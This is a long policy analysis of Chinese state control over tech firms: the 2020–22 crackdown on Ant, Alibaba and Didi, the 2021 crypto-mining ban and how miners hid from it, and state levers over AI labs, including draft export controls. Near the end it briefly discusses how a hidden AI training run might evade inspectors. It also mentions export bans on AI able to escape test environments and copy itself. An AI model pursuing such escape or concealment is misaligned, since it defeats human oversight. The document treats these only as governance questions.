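Financial risk is the most natural explanation for Ant. Its prospectus showed about 1.7 trillion yuan of consumer loans in June 2020, and partner banks or buyers of securities had funded about 98% of them. Ant earned fees for finding and scoring borrowers while others bore nearly all the losses. Regulators in any country would have been uneasy about this arrangement, and Chinese officials had recently cleaned up after the collapse of thousands of online peer-to-peer lenders. An industry source quoted in AVCJ's *Taming the giants* said officials should regulate Ant like a bank because its main business was lending.

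The timing is harder to explain by financial risk. The securities regulator had read the prospectus and approved the listing only days before Ma spoke. Perhaps the agencies were poorly coordinated, and one approved the sale while others were still drafting lending rules. Acting before the listing was also better than acting after it, when millions of small shareholders would have borne the loss. But financial risk does not account for the actions against Alibaba and Didi.

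**Monopoly** fits Alibaba best. Merchants had complained about exclusive deals for years, and SAMR later brought similar cases against companies whose founders had not picked a fight with anyone. The rates at which regulators fined four companies are informative:

| Company | Date | Main charge | Fine (yuan) | Share of annual revenue |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alibaba | April 2021 | Exclusive deals with merchants | 18.2 billion | 4% |
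| Meituan (food delivery) | October 2021 | Exclusive deals with merchants | 3.4 billion | 3% |
| Didi | July 2022 | Illegal data collection; risk to national security | 8.0 billion | Over 4% |
| Trip.com (travel) | July 2026 | Exclusive deals with hotels and control of their prices | 3.5 billion | 7.5% |

Trip.com's rate was a record for an abuse case against a Chinese platform, according to Mondaq's *A Costly Trip*, and SAMR confiscated another 1.66 billion yuan in illegal gains. Alibaba's rate was a little over half of Trip.com's, and it probably would have been higher if SAMR had set the fine mainly to humiliate Ma. The fine by itself is weak evidence of a political motive. The raid is better evidence, because the practice had gone on for five years and SAMR arrived two months after the speech.

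**Data security** is a plausible explanation for the action against Didi. The company held detailed records of where Chinese people travelled, and a US law passed in 2020 gave foreign companies three years to open their accounts to American inspectors or leave American exchanges. The CAC acted within two days of the listing and then wrote the concern into its rules. But it did not publish its national security findings, so outsiders cannot judge how serious the danger was. Data security also cannot explain the action against Ant, which planned to list only in Shanghai and Hong Kong.

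**Fear of rival power** is the one explanation that covers all three companies. Ma had criticised regulators in public and become more popular for it, and Didi had reportedly ignored a warning. The Party's slogan at the time was about stopping the "disorderly expansion of capital". The Party had also begun to tighten control before Ma spoke, with a directive in September 2020 on strengthening its political work among private businesspeople. The strongest evidence is that Ma lost control of Ant. Bank supervision alone does not require that, and regulators could have made Ant hold more capital while leaving Ma with his votes.

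However, *Does Fintech Promote Entrepreneurship?*, from the Council on Economic Policies, found no evidence that Beijing had tried to turn the platforms into state-owned enterprises or shrink the private sector's share of the economy. This is a good objection to the idea that the Party wanted to own these companies, but a weaker one to the idea that it wanted them to be obedient, which requires much less than ownership.

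Zhang's *High Wire* (2024) examines the crackdown through its effects on antitrust, data and labour enforcement. She describes Chinese regulation as hierarchical, volatile and fragile, and in an interview with The Strategist, *Chinese innovation, regulation and AI*, she spoke of "repeated cycles of policy easing and tightening". Her account suggests that before the 2020 crackdown the central bank, SAMR and the CAC each had grievances but held back while the leadership favoured growth. Once the leaders showed displeasure, every agency would have had reason to act at once, using the law it knew best. This explanation fits the record better than any single motive does. Political concern probably decided when officials acted and how far they went with Ma, while the financial, antitrust and data problems were real and gave them grounds for the charges.

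### What the crackdown cost

The biggest losses were on the stock market. The day after the Didi ban, Tencent, Alibaba, Meituan and Kuaishou together lost $60 billion in value, according to The Economist's *Didi's removal from China's app stores marks a growing crackdown*. Alibaba's New York shares fell from a peak of about $317 in October 2020 to about $63 two years later. Ant would have been worth more than $300 billion at its listing price, but it valued itself at about $79 billion when it offered to buy back shares in July 2023.

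Press estimates of the total loss for Chinese technology companies often exceed $1 trillion. Regulation caused only part of that, since American interest rates rose sharply in 2022 and China's pandemic lockdowns kept shoppers at home. Founders bore some of the loss, but foreign funds also lost heavily, and China's national pension reserve held shares in Ant.

*When Platform Antitrust Chills Entrepreneurship*, by Rong, Sokol and colleagues, gives a more careful estimate for start-ups. It compares investment and new companies from 2020 to 2022 in 41 industries where big platforms such as Alibaba, Tencent and Didi had been heavily involved with those in 127 other industries. It uses a method called difference-in-differences, which takes the change in the exposed industries after SAMR's antitrust guidelines of February 2021 and subtracts the change in the others. Anything that hit both groups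 equally, such as a general slowdown, cancels out. Monthly investments fell by 22.66% relative to the comparison group, and the number of new companies fell by 17.37%. The drop in investment was mostly in early-stage funding. Investors did not seem to be moving their money abroad, and new founders tended to avoid business models that resembled those of the big platforms.

The percentages are less exact than they look, for two reasons. The guidelines came amid other actions against the same industries, including the cancelled Ant listing and the review of Didi, so the estimate probably reflects the whole crackdown rather than antitrust policy alone. Also, if some investors moved from the exposed industries into the comparison group, that raised the comparison group's figures, and the method overstates the loss to the country.

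The crackdown appears to have redirected investment. Zhang finds that it steered investors away from consumer businesses and towards the "hardcore" technologies that China needs to overtake the United States. The state also contributed to this shift. A source told KrASIA that significant investment was flowing into university laboratories working on cutting-edge technologies (*China's "entrepreneurship for everyone" era ends as state sets agenda*).

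Rong and colleagues counted deals and companies rather than inventions, so their study can't settle whether China became less innovative. The country probably lost some consumer apps and gained some funding for chips, robots and other hard technology, which a leadership worried about the United States may have considered a fair exchange. The Party accepted very large losses, but they fell mainly on the part of the technology industry it valued least, so the episode may have involved less restraint than the size of the losses suggests.

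### The retreat

The campaign was at its harshest for about a year and a half. In March and April 2022 senior officials promised support for the platform companies, although the CAC had not yet fined Didi. The economy grew by only 3% that year against a target of about 5.5%. In December the annual economic conference endorsed platforms as drivers of growth, jobs and global competition, according to the Council on Economic Policies. Didi could register new users again in January 2023. Ant paid a 7.1 billion yuan fine that July, and regulators declared most of its problems corrected. SAMR announced on 30 August 2024 that Alibaba's three years of "rectification" were over.

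Sheehan's explanation, that ChatGPT had exposed a gap with the United States, can account for only part of the change. The first promises of support came more than six months before ChatGPT appeared, so worry about growth must have started the reversal, though worry about AI may have reinforced it. The sequence also fits the broader idea that Beijing tightens control when it feels confident and loosens it when it does not. It stopped Ant's listing while the economy was recovering strongly from the first wave of the pandemic. A simpler possibility is that the companies had submitted and officials had got most of what they wanted.

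Ma gradually returned to public view. *Jack Ma pushes AI drive in rare speech since Ant crackdown* (Lulu Yilun Chen, 2024) covers one of his few public speeches in those years. On 17 February 2025 he sat in the front row when Xi met private entrepreneurs in Beijing. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, also attended. The founders of Huawei, the carmaker BYD and the robot maker Unitree were among those who spoke, while Jack Ma and Tencent's Pony Ma listened. Xi encouraged the entrepreneurs to expand and told them to serve the country, obey the law and help others to prosper. The choice of speakers fits Zhang's point about hard technology. Xi was welcoming back founders whose companies he needed, while making clear that he set the terms.

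Beijing kept some of the control it had gained. Ma did not recover his votes at Ant, and the state's golden shares arrived just as the crackdown was ending, as the South China Morning Post noted in *China's government to take 'golden shares' in Alibaba, Tencent*. The state dropped the measures that were hurting it, such as blocked listings, banned apps and open-ended investigations, and kept those that did it almost no harm.

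Antitrust enforcement has also returned in a milder form. Frank Chen (2026) reported in *'Not a crackdown'* that regulators were publicly naming offenders again, though analysts thought the aim was to keep order in the market rather than repeat 2021. By September SAMR had penalised Trip.com and was investigating units of Meituan and Alibaba. At the same time, officials were courting private business. In October 2026 the head of the NDRC promised executives, including one from an AI company, more support for the economy, according to The Standard's *NDRC chairman pledges Q4 counter-cyclical adjustment, lifts full-year GDP to 5pc*.

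Investors still remember the crackdown. On 22 October 2026 the Hang Seng Tech Index, which tracks Chinese technology shares in Hong Kong, fell 5%, its worst day of the year, after SAMR summoned e-commerce companies to a meeting about product quality (The Business Times, *Is the market pricing in too much regulatory fear?*). SAMR had imposed no penalties. Investors were already nervous about the companies' heavy spending on AI, but a routine meeting would probably not have had this effect if they had trusted the regulator to stop there.

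The Party could keep ownership limits on AI labs for decades, because a state share with a veto, or a rule denying a founder a majority of votes, costs little to maintain. A cap on computing power would be more like the 2021 campaign, because it would keep costing money for as long as it lasted. It would also be harder to sustain, because the customers Alibaba lost usually went to another Chinese company, while a weakened AI lab would fall behind American ones. Officials began to retreat in 2022 when growth slowed, even though they could tolerate weakening the companies they were disciplining.

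## The 2021 ban on cryptocurrency mining

While regulators were disciplining Ant and Didi, Beijing also tried to shut down cryptocurrency mining, an industry built on computing power. Miners run specialised computers that compete to solve a numerical puzzle by guessing. The winner adds the next batch of transactions to the currency's shared ledger and earns new coins, so mining is profitable wherever the coins are worth more than the machines and electricity cost.

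The mining ban is the closest Chinese precedent for a capability limit on AI, because officials had to find profitable machines that used a lot of electricity and switch them off. Miners measure their computing power as hashrate, the number of guesses their machines make each second, usually in exahashes per second (EH/s). One exahash is a billion billion guesses.

Rauchs (2021), in *New data reveals timeline of China's bitcoin mining exodus*, estimated that China's share of Bitcoin's hashrate had already fallen before the ban, from 75.5% in September 2019 to 46% in April 2021, as mining grew in the United States and Kazakhstan. Many Chinese miners moved their machines with the seasons. During the 2020 rainy season, when Sichuan's dams produced cheap electricity, the province's share of the country's mining rose from 14.9% to 61.1%, while the share of coal-powered Xinjiang fell from 55.1%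 to 9.6%.

### The shutdown

On 21 May 2021 Vice-Premier Liu He chaired a meeting of the State Council's financial stability committee, which called on officials to "combat mining and trading of bitcoin". The official summary, the State Council's *Vice-premier calls on preventing financial risks* (2021), puts those words at the end of a long sentence that is mostly about financial risk and small banks. The summary gives no deadline or method.

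Provinces closed the mines. In March, before the committee met, Inner Mongolia had announced that it would shut its mines because it was missing its energy targets. That spring it opened a platform for the public to report miners and then proposed tough penalties, as Carbon Brief's *China Briefing, 27 May 2021* (2021) reported. Qinghai also ordered its mines to close. In Sichuan, power companies cut off electricity to every mine at midnight on 20 June, according to Chinese media cited by Hong Kong Free Press (2021). The next day the central bank summoned the big state banks and Ant's Alipay, which promised to cut off money for speculative trading, according to the People's Bank of China's *The PBC had a regulatory talk with banks and payment institutions* (2021).

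Two notices in September turned the campaign into national policy. The People's Bank of China and nine other bodies signed the *Notice on Further Preventing and Resolving the Risks of Virtual Currency Trading*, which declared all virtual currency business illegal, including services that foreign exchanges sold online to Chinese residents. It gave provincial governments overall responsibility for enforcement.

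The NDRC led the notice on mining. According to Xinhua's *China to tighten clampdown on virtual currency mining* (2021), the notice prohibited new mines, labelled the industry "to be eliminated", barred power generators from supplying miners and ended public funding for new projects. Banning new mines also became a criterion for judging how well local governments saved energy. Ouyang's *More crackdowns aimed at currency mining underway* (2021) reports that in November the NDRC said it would focus on industrial-scale mines and state-owned bodies that mined, and would consider punitive prices for people who mined on cheap household electricity.

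### Money, coal and regime security

Officials gave financial risk as their first reason. The committee wanted to stop individual risks from spreading to society, according to Global Times' *China re-stresses crackdown on Bitcoin mining and trading during high-level meeting* (2021). The central bank's September notice linked virtual currencies to gambling, fraud, pyramid schemes and money laundering.

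Capital flight, the movement of savings out of the country against the government's wishes, was another reason. In June the central bank complained of "illegal cross-border asset transfers", in the words of a summary by the law firm Baker McKenzie (2021). China allows each person to buy only $50,000 of foreign currency a year. A miner can get around that limit by paying for machines and power in yuan and selling the coins abroad for dollars.

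The NDRC justified the ban on the grounds that mining used a great deal of electricity, produced high carbon emissions and contributed little to the economy. *What helped spur China's crypto crackdown?* (2021), a Bloomberg report carried by Fortune, said officials had concluded that miners' demand for power was encouraging illicit coal mining, which endangered lives and undermined Xi's environmental goals.

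Regime security explains the ban on trading better than the ban on mining. The Party relies on banks to see and stop flows of money, and Bitcoin lets people move money without a bank. Investors who lose their savings may also protest, as many did when China's peer-to-peer lenders collapsed. But closing Chinese mines did little to weaken Bitcoin, since anyone in Shanghai who could reach a foreign exchange could still buy coins mined in Texas. The September notice on trading cites "national security and social stability", but Xi's doctrine defines national security so broadly that officials can attach the phrase to almost any financial rule.

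Energy policy fits the mining ban more closely. Inner Mongolia acted to meet an energy target, and the NDRC judged other provinces by the same kind of measure. The timing fits too. In 2019, when Bitcoin was just as independent of the banks, the NDRC proposed listing mining as an industry to eliminate but then dropped the idea. By 2021 Xi had promised that China's carbon emissions would peak before 2030, and a much higher Bitcoin price had made mining more attractive. The leadership's dislike of private money probably made the decision easier, but mining employed few people and burned scarce coal, so it had few defenders anyway.

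### How much mining survived

Researchers cannot count hidden mines directly. Most miners join pools, which combine their members' guesses and share out the rewards, and a pool can see where each connection appears to come from. Four pools, which together had about 37% of the world's hashrate in mid-2021, gave the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance at the University of Cambridge their total hashrate by location. The centre used these pools as a sample of the whole network. Its figures for the period after the ban are in *Geographic shift* (Rauchs, 2021) and *Bitcoin mining* (Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, 2022).

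The main source for recent years is Hashrate Index, a data service run by the mining company Luxor. *Top 10 Bitcoin Mining Countries of 2026* (Hashrate Index, 2026) explains that the service combines pool data with data on sales of mining machines and the spread of the software that runs them. The table's late-2025 figure comes from Hashrate Index's *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (2025), and its latest figure from Philpot's *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (2026).

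| Date | China's estimated share of Bitcoin hashrate | Source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| September 2019 | 75.5% | Rauchs |
| April 2021 | 46% | Rauchs |
| July–August 2021 | About zero | Rauchs |
| September 2021 | 22.3% | Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance |
| January 2022 | 21.1% | Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance |
| Late 2025 | 14.1% | Hashrate Index |
| June 2026 | 12.2% | Philpot |

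The zero is almost certainly wrong. The Cambridge centre itself points out that miners could not have found or built hidden sites for a fifth of the world's hashrate in a single month. It thinks that many kept running through the summer and used virtual private networks (VPNs) or other proxies to make their machines appear to be abroad. Germany and Ireland had large shares, even though the centre knew of no significant mines in either country. Once the first shock had passed, miners seem to have switched to proxies inside China, partly because sending traffic through distant proxies slows the connection and reduces their income.

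Anyone can estimate the world's total mining power from how fast the network adds blocks of transactions, regardless of where miners claim to be. That total fell by 38% in June 2021, so the shutdown was real and very large. A fall of that size would have left about a sixth of China's machines running if the country still had the 46% share it held in April, and hardly any if its share had already slipped below 40%.

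China's share in the Cambridge sample may also be too high, because three of the four pools had Chinese origins and may have attracted more Chinese miners than the average pool. Hashrate Index uses a different method, so part of the apparent fall between 2022 and 2025 may come from the change of source.

Chinese hashrate can also grow while China's share of the global total shrinks. Between September 2021 and January 2022 China's share dipped slightly, but the network was expanding, and the Cambridge figures imply that Chinese hashrate rose from about 30 to 40 EH/s. Philpot's estimate for June 2026 is 115 EH/s, twice the global hashrate at its low point in June 2021. New machines make far more guesses with the same electricity, so Chinese miners may still be using less power than before the ban.

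The authorities were still trying to enforce the ban in December 2025, when inspectors went into Xinjiang. *China BTC miners shut down roughly 1.3 GW in Xinjiang* (Harper, 2025) cited industry sources who thought that about 100 EH/s had gone offline. *Bitcoin Network Shrugs off China Crackdown* (TheEnergyMag, 2025) examined individual pools and found that most of the drop came from American ones, during a cold snap that had led miners in the US to cut their power use. Most pools with Chinese origins recovered within days, leaving a lasting loss of around 20 EH/s.

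The lower figure is more convincing. Hashrate Index's estimates for China fell by about 25 EH/s between late 2025 and March 2026, probably partly because Bitcoin's price slumped. Some miners in Xinjiang may have switched off their machines only until the inspectors left.

### Why the ban leaked

Local governments had reasons to tolerate mining, which brought in revenue and let poor districts claim a high-tech industry. According to an article on the Chinese news site Huanqiu, some localities had built mining projects, and some projects were disguised as cloud computing or data centres to escape regulation. The NDRC's notice banned promoting mining as part of the digital economy, presumably because people had been doing so.

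Some local officials had actively helped miners. Xiao Yi, a former Party secretary of Fuzhou in Jiangxi province, received a life sentence in 2023 for bribery and abuse of power, which included helping a mining company with subsidies and electricity. Harper alleges that favouritism towards people close to the Party has kept some mines open since the ban, but gives no examples.

The central government tried to change these incentives by counting new mines against local officials. That may have worked well against visible mines. But an official who uncovers a hidden mine also reveals that it was operating in his district, so he may do better to leave it alone unless his superiors are likely to find it themselves.

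Spare electricity also helps miners. Dams in the south-west can produce more power in the rainy season than the grid can carry, and remote plants in Xinjiang have a similar problem. Their owners would rather sell the surplus to a miner than waste it. If the miner connects directly to the plant, the grid company can't see the demand or cut off the supply.

According to the Cambridge centre, miners hide mainly by using off-grid power and spreading their operations across small, scattered sites. Xinjiang, which covers about a sixth of China, seems to be the most popular location, but TheEnergyMag's *Bitcoin's Shadow Hash in Xinjiang, China* (2025) relies on industry sources for this because no public data break down Chinese mining by region. TheEnergyMag also suggests that the authorities tolerated remote mines there until some operators boasted about them on social media. The 2025 inspections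 may therefore have been a response to embarrassment as much as to the mining itself.

Trading also continued despite the 2021 rules. In late 2025 the courts, the central bank and other central bodies met again to enforce them, according to the People's Bank of China's *A Joint Meeting convened to Curb Speculations in Virtual Currency Trading*.

### Hiding a mine and hiding a training run

A large AI training run would be harder to hide than a mine, mainly because its chips have to work together. Each mining machine guesses on its own, so an owner can spread a thousand of them over ten valleys and lose very little output. In training, thousands of chips adjust one shared model and constantly exchange results, so developers usually put them on one site, or on a few sites joined by very fast links.

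Their cost and power needs also make AI sites conspicuous. Frances (2026), in *Mining Faces AI Competition*, puts the cost of a mine at $0.7–1 million per megawatt and that of AI infrastructure at $8–15 million. A 100-megawatt AI site would therefore cost around a billion dollars, and its owner would need a large power connection, heavy cooling equipment and chips from one of a few suppliers. Ministries could check the records of all of these. Miners can switch off when inspectors arrive and restart a week later, as some in Xinjiang may have done, but AI sites need almost continuous power.

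Inspectors who find a cryptocurrency mine know at once that it is illegal, since mining machines can do almost nothing else. An AI data centre, by contrast, is a lawful business that officials encourage. It could be used to answer users' questions one week and to train a model above a legal cap the next, and a satellite photograph would not show the difference. AI also has no public measure like Bitcoin's hashrate that would show a sudden rise or fall in training worldwide. Developers are getting better at dividing training between distant sites, so the physical clues may become weaker.

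Inspectors would need access to the chips' activity logs, or would have to trust the operators. Shanghai mostly trusted the operators when it looked for miners in ordinary data centres. In 2022 the city's economy and informatisation commission and its planning agency told operators to inspect their own sites, stop any mining by themselves or their customers, and return a signed pledge by 25 June. Operators who broke the pledge faced higher electricity prices and a mark on their public credit record. Self-inspection may work for a practice that most operators have no stake in, but it would be a weak way to police a lab whose future depends on its next model.

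### What Beijing gave up and what it kept

By August 2021 the American share of mining had risen to 35.4%, from 16.8% in April, and Kazakhstan's had more than doubled to 18.1%. Beijing had given up the lead to the United States in an industry that China had dominated, and it has never tried to regain it. This is a case of self-enforcing restraint, and the leadership has kept to it for five years.

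Officials kept the parts of the technology that they could control. The NDRC's notice told them to distinguish mining from blockchain (the shared-ledger technology behind Bitcoin), big data and cloud computing. In 2020 a state research centre, China Mobile and the card company UnionPay helped launch a national blockchain network for business, and the authorities know who operates it. The central bank was also testing the digital yuan, an electronic form of the national currency. It issues the money, banks and payment companies distribute it, and the authorities can trace payments when they need to.

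China advanced its own digital currency in the same year that it banned mining. *聊聊金融科技的 2021（六）* (Quan, Liao and colleagues, 2021), a review by lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun, describes wide new trials of the digital yuan alongside a series of rules against private currencies. In March 2021, eight weeks before Liu's committee condemned mining, the NDRC, the central bank and other agencies called for faster progress on the digital yuan.

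Beijing probably did not ban Bitcoin to make room for the digital yuan. The central bank had been working on the digital yuan since 2014, and its nearest competitors at home were Alipay and WeChat Pay, which Chinese people already used for everyday payments. The digital yuan does not need mining, so the state had no use for the mines when it replaced the private currency with its own.

Some governments ban mining but continue to mine themselves. Philpot reports that Venezuela confirmed a total ban in May 2026 while the state kept running most of the country's mines. There is no public evidence that Beijing did the same, and the NDRC made mining by state-owned bodies one of its main targets. Chinese leaders could apply the ban consistently because mining, unlike advanced AI, offered them no military or scientific advantage.

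## State shareholders, travel limits and export controls at AI labs since 2025

Unlike Bitcoin mining, advanced AI offers military and scientific advantages, and since 2025 Beijing has treated its AI labs as assets worth keeping. It has restricted where their people travel, reversed the sale of a start-up to an American company, invested state money in DeepSeek and proposed export controls on the best models. These steps tighten the Party's control over the industry, but none limits how powerful a model the labs may train.

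### Travel limits on founders and researchers

Most of what outsiders know about the travel limits comes from unnamed sources. Early in 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities were telling leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid the United States. Its sources said officials feared that travellers would reveal China's progress in AI. The officials also feared that a foreign government might detain an executive as a bargaining chip, as they think happened to Meng Wanzhou of Huawei, whom Canada arrested in 2018 at Washington's request. People who went anyway had to report their plans beforehand and brief officials on their return.

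By July 2026, The Straits Times had published a report that China had expanded travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms. State employees with access to secrets have long needed permission to go abroad, and many have to hand in their passports. The newer curbs seem to extend this system to people who have never worked for the state.

China's exit and entry law lets a government department stop any citizen from leaving if their departure might endanger national security or interests, so officials do not need a special rule to restrict travel by AI lab staff. Without a published rule, though, it is hard to tell how many people the curbs cover, or how often officials refuse permission rather than discourage a trip.

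The curbs don't limit what a lab may build. They may slow research a little, because engineers learn from conferences and from former colleagues abroad. But they also make it harder for American companies to hire those engineers, which probably helps Chinese labs more than the missed conferences hurt them. The curbs could also hinder a joint slowdown, since Chinese and American specialists would have to meet to work out how each country could check on the other.

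### The order to undo Meta's purchase of Manus

In March 2025, Manus released an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks with other software on a user's behalf. Its Chinese founders had built the agent in China but moved the company's headquarters to Singapore that summer. Meta announced in late December that it would buy Manus. On 8 January 2026 the Ministry of Commerce said it would examine whether the deal complied with Chinese law on technology exports and overseas investment. In March the Financial Times, citing unnamed sources, reported that officials had called two of the founders to a meeting in Beijing and then barred them from leaving the country.

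The outcome is much better documented than the alleged exit bans. In April the NDRC, China's state planning agency, ordered Meta to undo its purchase of Manus, a deal The Straits Times puts at $2 billion. The NDRC used the security review of foreign investment, which was designed for foreigners buying into companies in China, even though Manus had already left the country. According to Peng's account of the $500 million that Manus raised afterwards, the two companies did separate. It is unclear whether Meta kept any know-how it gained while it owned Manus.

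Beijing then applied the same approach more widely. In early June it issued rules that tightened control over overseas deals involving Chinese investors, technology or data. Three unnamed people told Reuters that officials were investigating whether Manus and other start-ups that had moved abroad had broken export control laws.

A founder who can move his company to Singapore and sell it to an American buyer has largely escaped the Party's reach, so the order against Manus's sale fits the fear of rival power. Ordinary economic nationalism explains it about as well. The United States also has a committee that reviews foreign purchases, and it has blocked Chinese buyers for years. The founders and investors lost a sale, but the order did not restrain AI development. Manus had built its agent largely on other companies' models, including Anthropic's Claude, and did not train a frontier model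 of its own.

### State money in DeepSeek

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, first funded the lab with profits from his hedge fund, High-Flyer, and had little need of outside shareholders, but the lab has since taken outside investment. BGR's *Who Owns DeepSeek, The Chinese AI Company?* puts DeepSeek's second funding round at about $15 billion, from backers that include Tencent and the battery maker CATL. It reports that 27% of this money is state-owned, and that the China National AI Industry Investment Fund contributed about $150 million. The central government set up that fund in 2025 with about 60 billion yuan (more than $8 billion).

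BGR, a consumer technology site, gives no source for these figures. They are roughly compatible with Peng's October 2026 report that DeepSeek was raising at least $12 billion, but the 27% figure needs better evidence.

Even if the 27% figure is right, it is the state's share of the funding round, not of the company. The state's part of the round comes to about $4 billion. BGR does not give DeepSeek's real valuation, but as an illustration, that sum would buy about 8% of the company if it were worth $50 billion after the round, and less than 3% if it were worth $150 billion. The national fund supplied only about 1% of the round, so it would own about 0.3% or 0.1% at those valuations. The state's money may also come from several bodies, such as city investment funds and state-owned companies, whose aims sometimes differ.

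The size of a stake is a poor guide to control, because the state can get a director and a veto with 1%, as it did through golden shares in other technology companies. Control depends more on the agreement between DeepSeek and its investors, which is not public. The national fund may have a board seat or a veto over a sale, or it may only hold shares as an investment. BGR reports that DeepSeek is considering a listing on Shanghai's STAR Market, an exchange for technology companies. A prospectus would have to name the main shareholders and could clarify much about the fund's role.

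For now, the money makes DeepSeek's models more powerful, because $15 billion buys a lot of chips, electricity and engineers, which are the main costs of training a large model. A government that wanted to limit how powerful DeepSeek's models become would have little reason to help pay for bigger ones.

The stake might still help the state restrain the lab later. A state investor with a veto could delay a release or stop a founder from moving abroad. It could also press managers to share a model with a ministry while keeping it from the public. An ownership limit gives the state more control over the lab, but whether development slows as a result depends on what China's leaders want.

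### How much influence the companies keep

In *Unpacking the State-Private Nexus in China’s AI Development Path*, Cheng and Lim (2025) argue that outsiders exaggerate how far the state commands AI companies. They examine the state's roles as investor, regulator and customer, using corporate constitutions, procurement contracts, policy documents and case studies of companies such as Baidu, Tencent, Huawei and iFlytek.

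As an investor, the state usually holds a minority stake. It exerts influence through board seats and preferred shares, which carry rights that ordinary shares lack, while private managers, often the founders, run the business. As a regulator, the central government sets goals, and local governments pursue them mainly through subsidies, tax breaks and grants. Companies also help shape the rules. As a customer, the state restricts what companies may do with its data, so they often train on public, synthetic or proprietary data instead. This undercuts the common idea that Chinese AI companies thrive because the government gives them unlimited data about its citizens.

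Later events support part of this argument. DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and other companies helped draft the 2025 safety standard for chatbots. The Ministry of Commerce said it had also consulted the main companies before publishing its October 2026 export-control proposal, which exempts most of the ways they do business abroad.

But documents do not record some of the most important kinds of pressure, and Cheng and Lim do not claim to capture every channel of state influence. A call telling a founder to cancel a trip would not appear in his company's constitution. They also published before the NDRC undid the Manus sale. That order suggests that a company can have a real say in the rules and still be unable to refuse an instruction.

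If Beijing decided to cap the computing power used in training, the labs probably could not stop it. But they would help write the details, and could easily persuade officials to set the cap above what any of their planned models would need.

### The July talks on foreign access

In June and early July 2026 the Ministry of Commerce, with the NDRC taking part, held meetings with AI companies, including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai, about restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models. Reuters learned of the talks from three unnamed people, and neither the ministries nor the companies responded to its questions. According to the report in The Straits Times, two of the sources said that officials had discussed limits on both closed and open models, and that the limits might cover only future models. Only one source said that officials had also discussed making any leak or theft of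 proprietary AI technology an offence under the national security law, and restricting who may fund Chinese AI start-ups.

American policy was probably one cause. In June Washington had barred foreign nationals from using Fable and Mythos, Anthropic's most advanced models, though it later lifted the controls on Fable. Two of the sources said the Chinese authorities were deeply worried that Mythos could exploit software vulnerabilities and that Washington might use it against China.

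A government with that worry could seek an agreement to limit such models. But Zhou Hongyi, who founded the cybersecurity company 360, has argued publicly that China needs to develop its own model as capable as the American Mythos. His company is a major supplier to the government, and Reuters reported his remarks alongside the officials' fears.

A group of Chinese legal experts had already sketched a stricter system at a roundtable in May, according to a summary in an official journal of the Supreme People's Court. Developers of basic open-source tools would only have to file paperwork. More advanced technology would face a security review, and the most sensitive frontier models could not be released publicly, or could be used only inside China. This system would have restrained the release of models, but the summary, as Reuters describes it, contains no limit on training them.

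### The draft export controls

On 16 October the Ministry of Commerce and the Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding 40 technologies to the catalogue of technologies whose export China bans or restricts. Of these, 23 concern AI, 12 solar power and 5 biomedicine. Companies would need a licence to export the restricted technologies and could not export the banned ones. In *技术出口目录修订（上篇）*, the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal (2026) counts 6 bans and 17 restrictions among the AI items.

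The most important restriction covers the core technology of large models. This includes the weights, source code and architecture, as well as methods for making training and use more efficient. An exporter would need a licence if the model met any one of these tests:

- It has at least 2 trillion parameters, the numbers that a model adjusts as it learns.
- Its training used at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations.
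- It ranks in the top ten on measures such as performance, usage or safety.

A separate entry restricts models trained on "important data", which the CAC defines broadly as information whose leak could endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public safety. The entry would not cover a model if such data were lawfully public, or if they made up no more than 0.1% of its training data and the developer met conditions such as preventing the model from reproducing them.

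Bloomberg's report in The Straits Times, *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026), combines the draft's two entries, so the size test would cover a model only if it had both important data and 2 trillion parameters. Jincheng Tongda & Neal treat the entries separately, as does Colville, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, in *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble*. Their reading is more convincing because both go through the draft item by item. It also makes the controls considerably wider, since a model such as Moonshot's Kimi K3 would be covered on size alone.

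The draft would ban the export of any model trained on "core data". Colville explains that this category covers data whose leak could do particularly serious harm to political security, the economy or public order, so this rule directly concerns regime security. Information control may also be the reason for some other entries, such as those on accurate deepfake detectors and on translation systems for languages spoken in China. Anyone with a good detector could keep adjusting a fake video until it passed. However, the draft does not state this reason, and the ministries may simply consider the tools valuable.

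Another proposed export ban covers AI that is highly successful at writing and running malicious code, evading cyber defences, escaping from isolated test environments and copying itself. Researchers who fear loss of control worry about several of these abilities, but the ban would still allow a Chinese lab to develop a system with all of them at home.

### Exemptions and registration

Under the draft, how a model leaves the country matters as much as how powerful it is. The table shows how the draft would treat a model that meets one of the tests for core technology but uses no core or important data. It is based on the commerce ministry's answers to reporters, in ITHome's transcript (2026), and the account by Jincheng Tongda & Neal.

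| Route abroad | Treatment under the draft |
| --- | --- |
| Foreign customers use the model through an app, website or programming interface | Not a technology export |
| A small version runs on users' own devices | Not a technology export |
| The developer publishes the weights | Automatic licence |
| The weights are already public | Outside the controls |
| The developer runs the model on its own cloud service abroad | Automatic licence possible |
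| The developer licenses the weights to a foreign company or installs the model on that company's servers | Ordinary licence |

With an automatic licence, a company can export almost as soon as it applies. A lab could therefore give a model to the whole world more easily than it could sell a copy to one foreign company. The ministry also promised automatic licences for Chinese companies' own computing centres abroad, for making chips abroad and for joint research that uses foreign resources. All three help Chinese labs get more computing power, and a government trying to slow the labs down would have started by restricting them.

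The ministry's stated purpose sounds closer to restraint. Its spokesperson said that managing these technologies would prevent misuse and ensure that AI "remains under human control", according to the English version in Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*. The ministry's examples concern attackers, such as criminals or hostile groups using hacking tools against infrastructure, defence companies or government systems. In these examples, human control means keeping AI away from people who would misuse it. The ministry also mentioned loss of control more generally and called for international talks on the subject.

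The proposed catalogue and its licences have not taken effect, but a temporary registration rule has. Since 16 October, companies must register with the Ministry of Commerce before exporting any of the 40 technologies, even in deals already under way. The rule covers selling the technology abroad, licensing it to a foreign user, and putting its Chinese owner under foreign control, as Meta's purchase of Manus did.

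ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) found no earlier revision of the catalogue that came with an interim registration system. It suggests that Beijing is collecting data on exports before it decides what to license.

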